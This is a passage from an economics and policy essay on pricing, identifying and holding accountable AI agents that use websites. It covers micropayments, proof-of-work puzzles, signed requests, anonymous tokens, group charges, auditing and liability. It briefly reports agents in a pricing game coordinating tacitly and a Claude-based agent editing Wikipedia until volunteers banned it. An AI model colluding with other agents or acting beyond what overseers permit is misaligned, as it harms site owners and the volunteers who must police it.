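The right is also unsettled on the web. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that American law gives sites wide freedom to block automated visitors. But an agent working through its user's own logged-in browser can be hard to tell from the user, and courts are still deciding how far the freedom to block extends. According to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, Cloudflare's customers can now set separate rules for search bots, training bots and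 agents, effective 15 September 2026. These rules give a site the right in practice, but only against bots that identify themselves.

### Agents as negotiators

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could make bargaining cheap enough to replace many taxes and bans. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a future in which everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If a family's child has asthma, their agent asks a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs the same road, the other agents drop their prices to zero. A uniform tax on diesel could not vary with these circumstances.

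In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to greatly lower the costs of finding trading partners, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious about the result. When job applications take little effort, for example, employers can receive so many that they struggle to pick out the right candidate. They think whether people gain overall is an empirical question.

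Making negotiation easier doesn't stop people from holding out. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each can demand most of the profit. Krier proposes that the homeowners' agents pool their minimum prices into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier argues that nobody would then gain by exaggerating, but this is true only if the payment doesn't depend on anyone's claim, as when the developer names a figure in advance. Suppose nine owners would accept $1,000 each and the tenth wants $5,000. The lowest equal payment that satisfies everyone is $5,000, so the tenth owner sets the price and may gain by claiming $6,000.

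Krier's second remedy is to make people pay a regular percentage of whatever price they claim. At 1%, someone who refused to sell for less than $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it is a tax that someone has to levy.

Unequal bargaining power is harder to fix. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that when a stronger agent negotiates with a weaker one, the weaker agent's user predictably loses. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford good ones, much as public defenders represent people in court. But better agents would not make the two sides equally rich. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a factory the right to pollute, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory gains. Krier therefore treats the starting distribution of rights as a political choice that agents can't make.

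Large companies can also keep bargaining difficult on purpose. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues' chapter, Rothschild warns that platforms can restrict how outside agents communicate with their services. Customers would then find it hard to leave, and the platforms would keep most of the gains.

A deal between two parties can also harm people who took no part in it. The weather site and the briefing company might agree that 40 cents is a fair price for seven o'clock, while the cyclist waits as before. Krier answers that agents could gather thousands of affected people into a coalition within moments. The cyclist's browser would then have to report to the site what a second of waiting is worth, and since a browser would lose nothing by reporting a high figure, every browser would report one. Bargaining also creates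 traffic, since someone's server has to answer each message. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents can run many negotiations at once and for longer than people would, because running them costs little.

### One paid request

The deals that exist on the web today are much simpler. A site posts a price, and an agent pays it or leaves. The protocol x402 takes its name from 402, "Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved for payments and that sites hardly used for decades. Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026) describes the exchange:

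1. The agent requests a page in the usual way.
2. The server sends a 402 reply that gives the price, the currency and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with proof of payment attached.
4. A payment service called a facilitator verifies the payment, and the server sends the page.

The currency is usually a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar. The buyer needs no account with the site, because proof of payment is enough to get in. This removes most of the effort of making a deal, but it also means the buyer and the site don't negotiate.

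Card payments are unsuitable because the fixed fee on each would exceed the price of a page. Cloudflare expects stablecoin payments to cost a fraction of a cent and settle in under a second. Even a fraction of a cent could exceed the right congestion charge for the weather site in a quiet hour. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a deferred version in which the agent commits immediately to pay but settles later, either for many requests together or under a subscription.

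Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare launched as a private trial in July 2025, also uses the 402 reply. A site owner can give each crawler free access, block it, or charge it a flat price per request that applies across the whole site. A crawler can state in its first request that it is willing to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. The Monetization Gateway, which Cloudflare announced a year later, extends charging to any caller and any resource, including data and software tools. It checks the payment before the request reaches the site's server, so unpaid requests don't add to the queue there. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells a tool for charging AI crawlers, and Splunk's *The Agent Economy* reports that AWS has built x402 into its delivery network.

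### What agents have paid so far

Publishers including Condé Nast, TIME and the Associated Press joined Pay Per Crawl early, according to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that its customers were sending more than a billion 402 ("Payment Required") replies a day, though some may only have invited the crawler's owner to get in touch about a licence. Neither Cloudflare nor the publishers appear to have released figures for how often crawlers paid or how much money the scheme raised.

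Payments over x402 are easier to count because they appear on public blockchains, but the published totals differ widely. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, an average of 26 cents. Visa gives an adjusted total of roughly $15 million in 109.6 million payments, an average of 14 cents. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which fits its totals only if "average" means typical and a few large payments make up most of the money.

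a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three payment totals for the same 30 days: $24 million in reports, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that traded with themselves or passed the same funds around. The publisher invests in cryptocurrency companies and would presumably prefer a larger number, which makes the low one more believable. All three totals include payments for data and software services, as well as payments by ordinary programs, so agents must have spent less than $1.6 million on web pages.

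In September 2026, *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (Mohanadasan, 2026) described a personal site where Claude paid the charge. By October, the Monetization Gateway was in a closed trial, and Cloudflare named the AI search company Ceramic.ai and the investors' network Stocktwits among the users charging agents. The payment technology works, but it's too early to tell whether many agents will pay or whether prices will change how often they visit.

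### Why a site's price differs from the external cost

Shahidi and colleagues see a "Pigouvian logic" in Pay Per Crawl, because operators pay for a burden they place on others. But nothing makes a site set its price equal to that burden. The table compares Mohanadasan's penny with the costs from earlier examples.

| Cost or charge | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth for 100-kilobyte pages at Read the Docs' rate | 0.7 cents |
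| Delay at the weather site, 50 requests a second | 1.1 cents |
| Delay at the weather site, 95 requests a second | $2.11 |
| A penny a page | $10 |

The penny is nearly five times the harm a request causes in the weather site's busiest hour and about 900 times the harm in a quiet one, so it doesn't measure congestion. It may still be a reasonable price for the content.

A site with no close competitor will also charge more than its costs. In the earlier example, 1,000 requests each do 1 cent of harm and are worth between 0 and 10 cents to their senders, so a charge of 1 cent stops the 100 worth less than the harm. If the site bears all the harm and nobody else offers the same page, its most profitable price is 5.5 cents, halfway between the harm and the highest value. That price stops 550 requests, including 450 worth more than the harm. Losing those 450 wastes about $10 of value, whereas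 free access would waste only 50 cents.

Some of that margin may be worth paying because it can fund the writing. At 1 cent a request, which covers only congestion, the site would earn $9 from 900 requests and bear $9 of harm. An article that costs $15 to write and has no other income wouldn't be written at that price. At 5.5 cents, the site would have about $20 left after the harm, enough to pay the writer. Competition limits such margins more for ordinary weather forecasts, which an agent can get free elsewhere, than for an exclusive news report.

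A site's price can also be too low. An owner who loses a fraction of a cent in advertising when the cyclist gives up has little reason to charge agents for the cyclist's wasted time. The owner can also ignore how the price affects other sites. If Open-Meteo charged for forecasts and wttr.in didn't, the author of the weather add-on could send every agent to wttr.in, which would move the queue there.

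Cloudflare's gateway could help sites match their prices more closely to congestion, because it will let each site's own software change prices automatically. None of Cloudflare's sample prices varies with how busy the server is, though one partly reflects the work involved by charging a tenth of a cent plus a cent per megabyte for an upload.

In other respects Cloudflare is moving away from congestion pricing. In July 2026, Matthew Conroy of Cloudflare announced a shift from Pay Per Crawl to Pay Per Use in *Making AI search smarter*. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since a bot may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results, and You.com lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. PPC Land noted that neither arrangement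 had public prices.

Suppose bots fetch one page 1,000 times without ever using it, and fetch another once and use it in 1,000 answers. If the site charges a cent per crawl, the first page earns $10 and the second earns a cent. If it charges a cent per use, the first earns nothing and the second earns $10. Charging per use better rewards useful writing, and it could partly replace lost advertising income. But it makes the 1,000 unused fetches free, and those are the ones that load the server. A site that wants both to pay its writers and to limit the load on its server needs one price per crawl and another per use.

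Payment per use also relies on the buyer's records. A site's owner can count requests but can't see the answers an AI company gives its customers. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), in the version that went on trial in September 2026, AI companies report their own use of the content and Cloudflare bills them for it.

The closest thing to one of Coase's bargains is a deal to reduce the repeated fetching of unchanged pages, which costs both sides money. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Such a deal is easier to reach because only a few parties have to agree, since Cloudflare can collect the information from a great many sites and sell it to a handful of AI companies.

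### Paying in wasted computation

A site can also require visitors to do computation instead of paying money. In this scheme, called proof of work, the server sends each visitor a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one to check. The visitor's computer must find a number that, when combined with text from the server and run through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result starting with a set number of binary zeros. Sixteen zeros take 65,536 attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles that number.

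Adam Back proposed Hashcash in 1997 to make bulk email expensive by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. Xe Iaso's Anubis, released in 2025, uses the same idea to protect websites from AI crawlers. The site needs no payment system and doesn't have to know who the visitor is. But solving puzzles uses up electricity, whereas a fee would transfer the operator's money to someone else.

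Puzzles also cost human visitors more than they cost bots. Suppose a puzzle takes one second on a rented processor that costs 4 cents an hour. The bot's operator pays about 1.1 cents per 1,000 requests, which is the right charge for the weather site in a quiet hour. The cyclist, whose time is worth $20 an hour, loses half a cent waiting for one puzzle, about 500 times what it costs the bot's operator. To match the busy-hour charge of $2.11 per 1,000 requests, the puzzle would have to take over three minutes, and longer on an old phone. Sites reduce the burden by letting visitors browse for days after solving one puzzle, but this also lets a crawler fetch thousands of pages after solving just one.

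Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton made a similar objection to Hashcash in 2004. They concluded that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate senders, partly because spammers could use hijacked computers.

The evidence on Anubis consists mostly of reports from the people who run it. GNOME, a free-software project, counted about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours in March 2025, and only about 3% passed the check. A price of a fraction of a cent is unlikely to have deterred the rest. Many crawlers probably didn't run the script that presents the puzzle, in which case Anubis blocked them because their software was too simple to attempt it. That works only until crawler developers adapt, and in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

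### The case for open access

Sites that charge agents or set them puzzles assume they may treat an agent worse than the person who sent it. Pattison and colleagues, a group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, disagree, arguing that someone who may use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead, just as they may choose their own browser. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges or handle tedious paperwork, help that is now available mainly to people who can afford assistants and lawyers. Sites that block agents deprive people of this help, and may do it to protect their own agents from competition.

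Pattison and colleagues attach two conditions. First, agents should identify themselves as authorized, and sites should disclose how they treat them. Second, any restriction should address a concrete harm in the least restrictive way that works, and its burdens should not outweigh its benefits. They accept server load as one such harm, but they think protecting advertising income may not justify a restriction, since people are already free to use ad blockers.

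Pattison and colleagues take seriously the load that open access puts on websites. Platforms have told them that an agent answering one question can cause twenty times as much traffic as a person would. At that rate, if one visitor in twenty switched to an agent, a site's traffic would almost double. They respond that most of the present load comes from crawlers collecting training data, that their principles wouldn't protect those crawlers, and that a site under real strain may impose limits based on cost. They apply the same reasoning to human reviewers. In March 2026 an agent built on Claude began to edit Wikipedia and write new pages, and Wikipedia banned it after volunteers noticed. They think the ban was compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers.

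Comparing an agent to a browser works less well when visits are frequent. Sites could let people load a page as often as they liked because people get tired, but an agent with the same rights does not get tired.

A charge that covers the harm an agent does to others in the queue would be easy to defend under these principles, because it is based on harm the site can demonstrate and restricts agents less than a block. Charging agents a penny for a page that people read for free would be harder to defend. Pattison and colleagues welcome small payments from agents to publishers, but they also want agents to have the same access as their users, and they don't say how much more than a person an agent may have to pay.

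## Can anyone measure what each agent does?

Apart from fees collected in advance, most ways of charging or limiting agents require information about particular operators. A limit on each operator works only if the site can tell operators apart, and a monthly bill requires the operator's name and an accurate count of its agents' actions. Whoever sets the charge or limit may not know who runs an agent, how much it did, or how much harm that caused.

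| Fact | Who can see it best | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | The company that hosts it | Agents that people run on their own computers |
| How much it did | Each site for its own pages, or a delivery network for many sites | Requests from agents that pass for people |
| How much harm it caused | The site, which can measure delay and server load | Each agent's share of the harm, and the value of the time people lost |

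A site can often measure the total harm but not how much of it each agent caused. For example, when a crawler pushes popular pages out of a cache, the server has to do extra work the next time people request those pages, and that work is logged under their requests instead of the crawler's. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "problem of many hands" for the general difficulty of holding one agent among many accountable.

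### Names that anyone can use

A program that requests a web page usually sends a short text identifying itself, called the User-Agent. The program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users sends the name ChatGPT-User, but any other program can send the same name. In February 2026 DataDome counted 16.4 million requests sent falsely under the name of one of Meta's crawlers and 7.9 million sent falsely under the name ChatGPT-User. Sites that charged according to the name in the User-Agent would have billed Meta and OpenAI for these requests.

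False names seem to make up a small share of the traffic, though. DataDome found the highest rate for PerplexityBot, at nearly 2.4% of requests. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one small site's logs, found that the network provider could not verify 0.4% of requests naming OpenAI's GPTBot and 2.1% of those naming Anthropic's ClaudeBot. About half of the ChatGPT-User requests were also unverified, but their daily count closely tracked that of the verified ones. The study concludes that the log probably recorded each of these fetches twice, for an unknown reason, in which case a bill based on it would have charged OpenAI twice.

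Agents that don't give a name are harder to count. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed different details to each visiting program, such as a different home town for the same person. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which visitors had supplied the text. Many of the chatbots used text from visitors that posed as ordinary browsers, and some of these visitors kept changing their names. Chatbots also often repeated details that the sites had shown only to search engines' crawlers. A site that billed by visit would have charged the search engine for those crawlers' visits, although the chatbot's users benefited too.

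Operators have good reason to hide that their agents are AI, because some websites refuse agents that identify themselves. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 different names and compared the results with the same requests under Chrome's name. About 21% of the sites refused ChatGPT-User, while 6% refused a bot with an unknown name and 0.5% refused Firefox. In a smaller sample, between 61% and 69% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the same program used Chrome's name. Fewer than 4% of the refusals included a request for payment, so an agent that identified itself could seldom pay for access.

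Sites can also check a request's internet address against lists that AI companies publish. Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses a published address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give Chen, Chen and Karray's imitation of it. But small operators often rent computers from cloud companies, which own the addresses, and buying a separate block of addresses is slow and expensive.

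A third method is to look for mistakes in how a program imitates a browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined six web agents and found that 89% of the requests from one of them, Browser Use, broke a rule that real browsers follow. Such mistakes can show that a visitor is automated, and perhaps which software it runs on, but not whom to bill. A developer who learns of a mistake can also fix it.

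### What a signature adds

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard that lets a site check an agent's identity. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The site fetches the published key from that address and checks that it matches the signature. It can store the key for later requests.

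A stranger can copy an agent's name but can't produce its signature. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms. A small operator can also sign its requests without owning any internet addresses.

The signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed the request. It doesn't identify the operator, and an agent can abandon one web address and start again at another, as Meunier and Major note. Cloudflare has separately asked AI companies to publish the legal entity responsible for each bot and a point of contact. A bill would need this information, but companies don't have to publish it.

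Billing would also need stricter signatures than the draft requires. If a signature covers only the name of the site, anyone who sees it can attach it to other requests to that site until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A thief could run up charges in someone else's name for up to a day. An operator can reduce this risk by also signing the address of the page and adding a number that the site accepts only once.

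Most requests still carry no signature, and a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a bot, a person or someone with something to hide. If sites charged only for signed requests, operators could avoid the charge by not signing, so signing would have to bring some advantage, such as priority over unsigned visitors when the server is busy. That advantage might go mainly to large operators. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that to get on Cloudflare's list of trusted agents, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic.

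### The person behind the agent

Large companies now host personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, for many people. A site may see that a request came from Muse without knowing which user sent it. If one user's agent reloads a page every second and the site blocks Muse, it also shuts out every other Muse user.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* set out an approach to this problem in November 2026. The company thinks sites should be able to recognize, serve and hold accountable a user who sends an agent, just as they could if the user visited directly (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). It announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, which is to take the work to the IETF, the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members.

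Cloudflare's customers can already apply a rule to one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. They apply it to a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account on a site. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) reports that site owners can also see how many requests each personal agent sends, but that passing information about the user through the agent is still a future goal.

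With these tools, a site could limit or perhaps bill one user of a shared agent, but only if the site's users have accounts, which the free weather site's users do not. Cloudflare's proposals also mainly concern agents hosted on a company's computers, and its post discusses agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, separately.

A code that lets a site recognize an account across visits also lets it record what that person's agent does. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejects a more direct way to identify users, extending Web Bot Auth to individuals, as an "unacceptable privacy risk". It describes an alternative in which an AI company gives each user, say, 100 tokens an hour. An issuer signs every token without seeing the number on it, and the site accepts each number only once. The site then knows that the visitor is within the limit, but nobody can tell which user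 used the token. The AI company has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer that caught it handing out too many tokens could stop trusting it.

Under the basic version of this scheme, a site that discovers an abusive user can't cancel that user's remaining tokens. Newer designs replace the tokens with a credential containing a hidden counter that goes down with each request. The counter could presumably hold a prepaid balance instead, so an agent could pay a charge without revealing whom it works for.

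*Moving past bots vs. humans* describes the underlying conflict, in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. A prepaid charge avoids part of this conflict, but it would not help someone seeking compensation for a larger harm.

Cloudflare also warns that a system built to prove one thing can later be used to require proof of others. Sites might start to require proof of an approved device, which would exclude people with older phones. Another plan, Private Access Control Tokens, would let sites that know their users are real people issue them anonymous tokens. Search Engine Journal reports that a user's browser could present these tokens to other sites to prove that a human is involved. Unless the issuers also limited the tokens, this proof would not show how many agents the human was running.

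### One operator under many names

An operator can get around a limit on each agent by using more names, so the limit's strength depends on what a new name costs. Suppose a site allows each agent 100 requests a day and counts agents by the web domain where they publish their keys. An operator who wants to send 10,000 requests a day can split them across 100 domains. If a domain costs $10 a year and allows 36,500 requests in that time, splitting costs the operator about 0.027 cents a request, roughly an eighth of the harm a request does at the weather site in its busiest hour. If the site counted each key address separately, splitting would cost almost nothing, because one domain can hold many addresses.

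A constant charge per request gives operators no reason to split. The table compares it with two common alternatives for an operator who sends 10,000 requests.

| Charge | One agent sends them all | 100 agents send 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0002 per request | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| First 100 free, then $0.0002 | $1.98 | $0 |
| First 100 at $0.0002, then half price | $1.01 | $2.00 |

A free allowance for each agent encourages operators to split their requests among more agents, and a bulk discount encourages them to combine requests. With a discount, small operators would send their requests through a reseller, making it even harder for the site to identify who was behind them. If C(n) is the charge for n requests, splitting or combining them leaves the total unchanged only when C(a) + C(b) = C(a + b) for every a and b, which requires a constant rate per request. The rate can still change with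 the time of day, rising at seven o'clock for example, as long as everyone pays the same rate at any given moment.

Operators could still run up a bill under one name and then abandon that name. The site can prevent this by asking for a deposit or payment in advance.

False names can also defeat an auction, including one that uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments described earlier. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara analysed the problem in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (2004). Suppose a site auctions two slots at seven o'clock. A delivery company and a news company each need both slots, which the delivery company values at 8 cents for the pair and the news company at 6 cents. If both bid honestly, the delivery company wins and pays 6 cents.

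Now suppose the news company uses two names and bids 9 cents for a single slot under each. The two bids total 18 cents, so both names win. Each name pays only what its presence costs the other bidders. If either one withdrew, the other's bid of 9 cents would still beat the delivery company's 8, so neither name costs the other bidders anything and both pay nothing. The news company gets the pair for free, although the delivery company values it more.

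Yokoo and colleagues proved that no voluntary auction of bundles can always choose the most valuable use and also prevent bidders from gaining by using false names. False names don't help when each bidder wants only one of several identical slots, as in the earlier example with agents A, B and C. A site could therefore run such an auction safely only if operators had no use for a second slot, which is unlikely for operators with many agents.

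### When counting costs more than it saves

Suppose a site receives 10 million requests a day and each does $0.0002 of harm. A charge of $0.0002 per request stops the 2 million that are worth less than that to their senders, which prevents $400 of harm a day. If the values of those 2 million requests are spread evenly between zero and $0.0002, the net gain is half the harm prevented, as in the earlier example of a 1-cent charge, or $200 a day.

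The site still has to meter the other 8 million requests. At $0.00001 each, metering costs $80 and the charge remains worthwhile. At $0.0001 each, it costs $800, and everyone together would be $600 a day better off without the charge. The break-even cost is $0.000025 a request, an eighth of the charge. More generally, metering pays when its cost per request is below

cq/(2(1 − q))

where c is the charge, set equal to the harm, and q is the share of requests that it stops. If the same charge stopped only 2% of requests, metering would have to cost less than about a hundredth of the charge. The site would collect more money in that case, but this would mostly be a transfer from operators, with little reduction in harm to pay for the metering.

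Checking signatures and issuing anonymous tokens are both cheap enough to be practical. If checking a signature takes a tenth of a millisecond on a processor that costs 4 cents an hour, 8 million checks take about 13 minutes and cost less than a cent. Cloudflare estimates that issuing basic anonymous tokens adds half a kilobyte of data per request. At the price Read the Docs paid for bandwidth, the extra data for 8 million requests would cost 28 cents.

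Processing payments and handling disputes cost much more. A payment fee of a hundredth of a cent per request would total $800, the point at which the charge becomes wasteful, so the site would have to combine many charges into one payment. An employee who spent four hours a day on disputed bills at $50 an hour would use up the $200 gain.

A site could reduce the work by checking one request in every 100, chosen at random, and multiplying the result by 100. An operator who sent a million requests would have about 10,000 in the sample, and the bill would typically be wrong by 1%. For an operator who sent 500 requests, the typical error would be about 45%, but that is less than 5 cents on a 10-cent bill.

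### When only the total is visible

Fertilizer washes off many farms into the same river, where an agency can measure the total pollution but not each farm's share. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), Kathleen Segerson proposed making each farm's payment depend on the total. Every farm pays for the whole excess when pollution is above a target, and receives a payment at the same rate when it is below. Segerson also considered a fixed penalty for missing the target.

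The cache of a delivery network presents a similar problem. Suppose ten AI companies crawl sites behind one network. The network can estimate how many extra pages the sites' servers have to produce because of the crawling, but it can't easily tell which crawler displaced which page. Each extra page does $0.0002 of harm, and the target is a million extra pages a day. Under Segerson's scheme, each company pays

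$0.0002 × (total − 1,000,000)

On a day with 1.5 million extra pages, each company pays $100. A company that causes one fewer page saves $0.0002, the same as under an ordinary charge, even though nobody has measured what it did. If the ten companies instead shared a single bill of $100, each would save only a tenth as much by cutting back, and the incentive would be too weak.

However, the payments total far more than the harm. The ten companies together pay $1,000 for $100 of excess harm, and 3,000 operators would pay $300,000 for the same harm. A careful company pays as much as a careless one, and they all pay more on days when an unrelated event disturbs the cache.

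The companies can also gain by colluding. Each page they don't crawl saves the group $0.002, ten times the harm that crawling it would do, so together they would give up useful crawling to collect payments for staying below the target. Those payments could attract new companies that joined only to receive them, and a company with two names would collect twice. Above the target, the charges could drive away a company whose crawling was worth more than the harm it did. The network also needs a complete list of the companies responsible, because a crawler that posed as human readers would raise the other companies' bills without being billed itself.

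Laboratory experiments with people support both the theory and some of the objections. In *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (2002), John Spraggon found that charges based on the group's total brought groups close to the target on average, though individual behavior varied widely. A fixed fine on the whole group worked less well. In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (2006), Vossler, Poe, Schulze and Segerson found that when participants could talk to each other, groups that faced both charges and payments cut back well beyond the target.

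Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas compared versions of the scheme in *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments* (2005). The version that included payments when pollution fell below the target left groups worse off than no policy, while the version that only charged for pollution above the target worked well. The second version seems safer for AI agents too, since the agents in Anthropic's pricing game coordinated without exchanging messages, but it would suit a small group of known companies much better than the open web.

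### Who checks the count?

A site that keeps the fees gains by counting too many requests, and an operator that reports its own activity gains by counting too few. Cloudflare's Pay Per Use trial relies on the second kind of report. An operator who cares only about money will report honestly if

chance of detection × fine > charge evaded

where the fine includes any repayment of the charge. Suppose an operator leaves out a million requests and so avoids $200 in charges. If an audit has a 5% chance of discovering this, the fine has to exceed $4,000. If comparing the report with sites' own logs raises the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $400 is enough. Neither fine will deter an operator who can abandon the name and disappear, which is another reason to require a deposit.

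The auditor also needs a reason to be honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

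The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different auditing system for two years. Under the new system, each plant had a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated some measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited reduced pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement.

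A regulator could organize audits of AI operators in the same way, collecting a fee from every operator into a common fund and assigning auditors at random. Repeat checks would be easier than at a factory. The regulator could run test websites, count exactly how many requests each operator's agents sent to them, and compare the counts with the auditor's figures. Seiden and colleagues' method of showing each visitor different details could help uncover agents that an operator had left out.

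Delivery networks could supply a continuous count, as chimney monitors did for the pollution market in the Gujarati city of Surat. But site owners choose and pay their delivery network, and a network that earns money by charging or blocking agents may gain from a high count, so its figures would need independent checks.

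## Could liability do the work instead?

Taxes, permits and fees all require someone to count what agents do before anyone knows whether a particular request did harm. Under liability, a court assesses the damage after it happens and orders whoever caused it to pay. Operators who expect this will treat future damages as a cost of running their agents, and nobody has to meter the millions of harmless requests. Liability works poorly for congestion because the harm from each operator is usually too small to sue over.

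### Damages as a price

If a task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 of damage, and the operator is sure to pay when it does, the expected damages are 5 cents. An operator who cares only about money will treat that like a 5-cent tax. Damages can also follow the harm more closely than a flat tax does, since the sender of a request that delays nobody pays nothing. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, adds in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that the state doesn't have to estimate the expected harm, since injurers pay for the harm that occurs.

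Liability law has two main rules. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard, known as due care. Suppose an injurer spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that strict liability makes the injurer bear that whole sum, so the injurer picks the best x. The negligence rule leads to the same x if the court sets due care correctly, because meeting the standard is cheaper than paying damages. But to set it correctly, the court has to know how much each precaution reduces the risk, while under strict liability it only has to observe the harm.

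People do more of a risky activity under negligence than under strict liability. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell considered drivers who take due care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so they ignore the risk when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability they make only trips worth more to them than the damages they expect to pay.

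The same thing would happen with agents. Suppose an operator could run a price-checking agent up to 1,000 times, and the runs' values to the operator are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents. A careless run does 6 cents of expected harm to the shops' sites. Pausing between requests and reusing saved pages costs the operator 1 cent a run and reduces the expected harm to 2 cents.

| Rule | Runs | Harm | Value left after harm and care |
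|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 1,000, all careless | $60 | −$10.00 |
| Negligence | 900, all careful | $18 | $22.50 |
| Strict liability | 700, all careful | $14 | $24.50 |

Negligence liability achieves most of the gain here because a cheap precaution removes most of the harm. It would do much less for the weather site. A court might find an operator careless for ignoring a site's instruction to wait before retrying, but 3,000 agents that each send one compliant request at seven would all pass that test. The resulting queue fits a kind of failure described by Reid and colleagues, which appears at the scale of a population and is beyond any single organisation's control.

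Courts mostly judge how carefully people act rather than how much they do, because, according to Shavell's survey, the amount of activity is hard to observe. Server logs make requests easier to count than car journeys, so a court could decide that checking a page every ten seconds is careless in itself. The court would then have to decide how often a page may reasonably be checked, which amounts to setting a quota.

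Strict liability would deal with the quantity of agent activity directly, but courts reserve it mainly for activities such as the use of explosives. Shavell (2024), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, writes that courts usually require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell would drop the second requirement because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. Agent traffic would probably meet neither requirement, because it is now common and the slow websites it causes are seldom dangerous.

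Compensation also weakens the victim's reason to prevent the harm. If operators reimbursed the volunteer for every delay, the volunteer would gain nothing by storing ready-made forecasts. Courts can partly fix this by refusing damages to a site that neglected an obvious precaution. But Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both sides' levels of activity right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. A tax can meet that requirement, since the operator pays the treasury for the full harm and the site is not compensated.

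### Shavell's comparison applied to congestion

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) lists four factors for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

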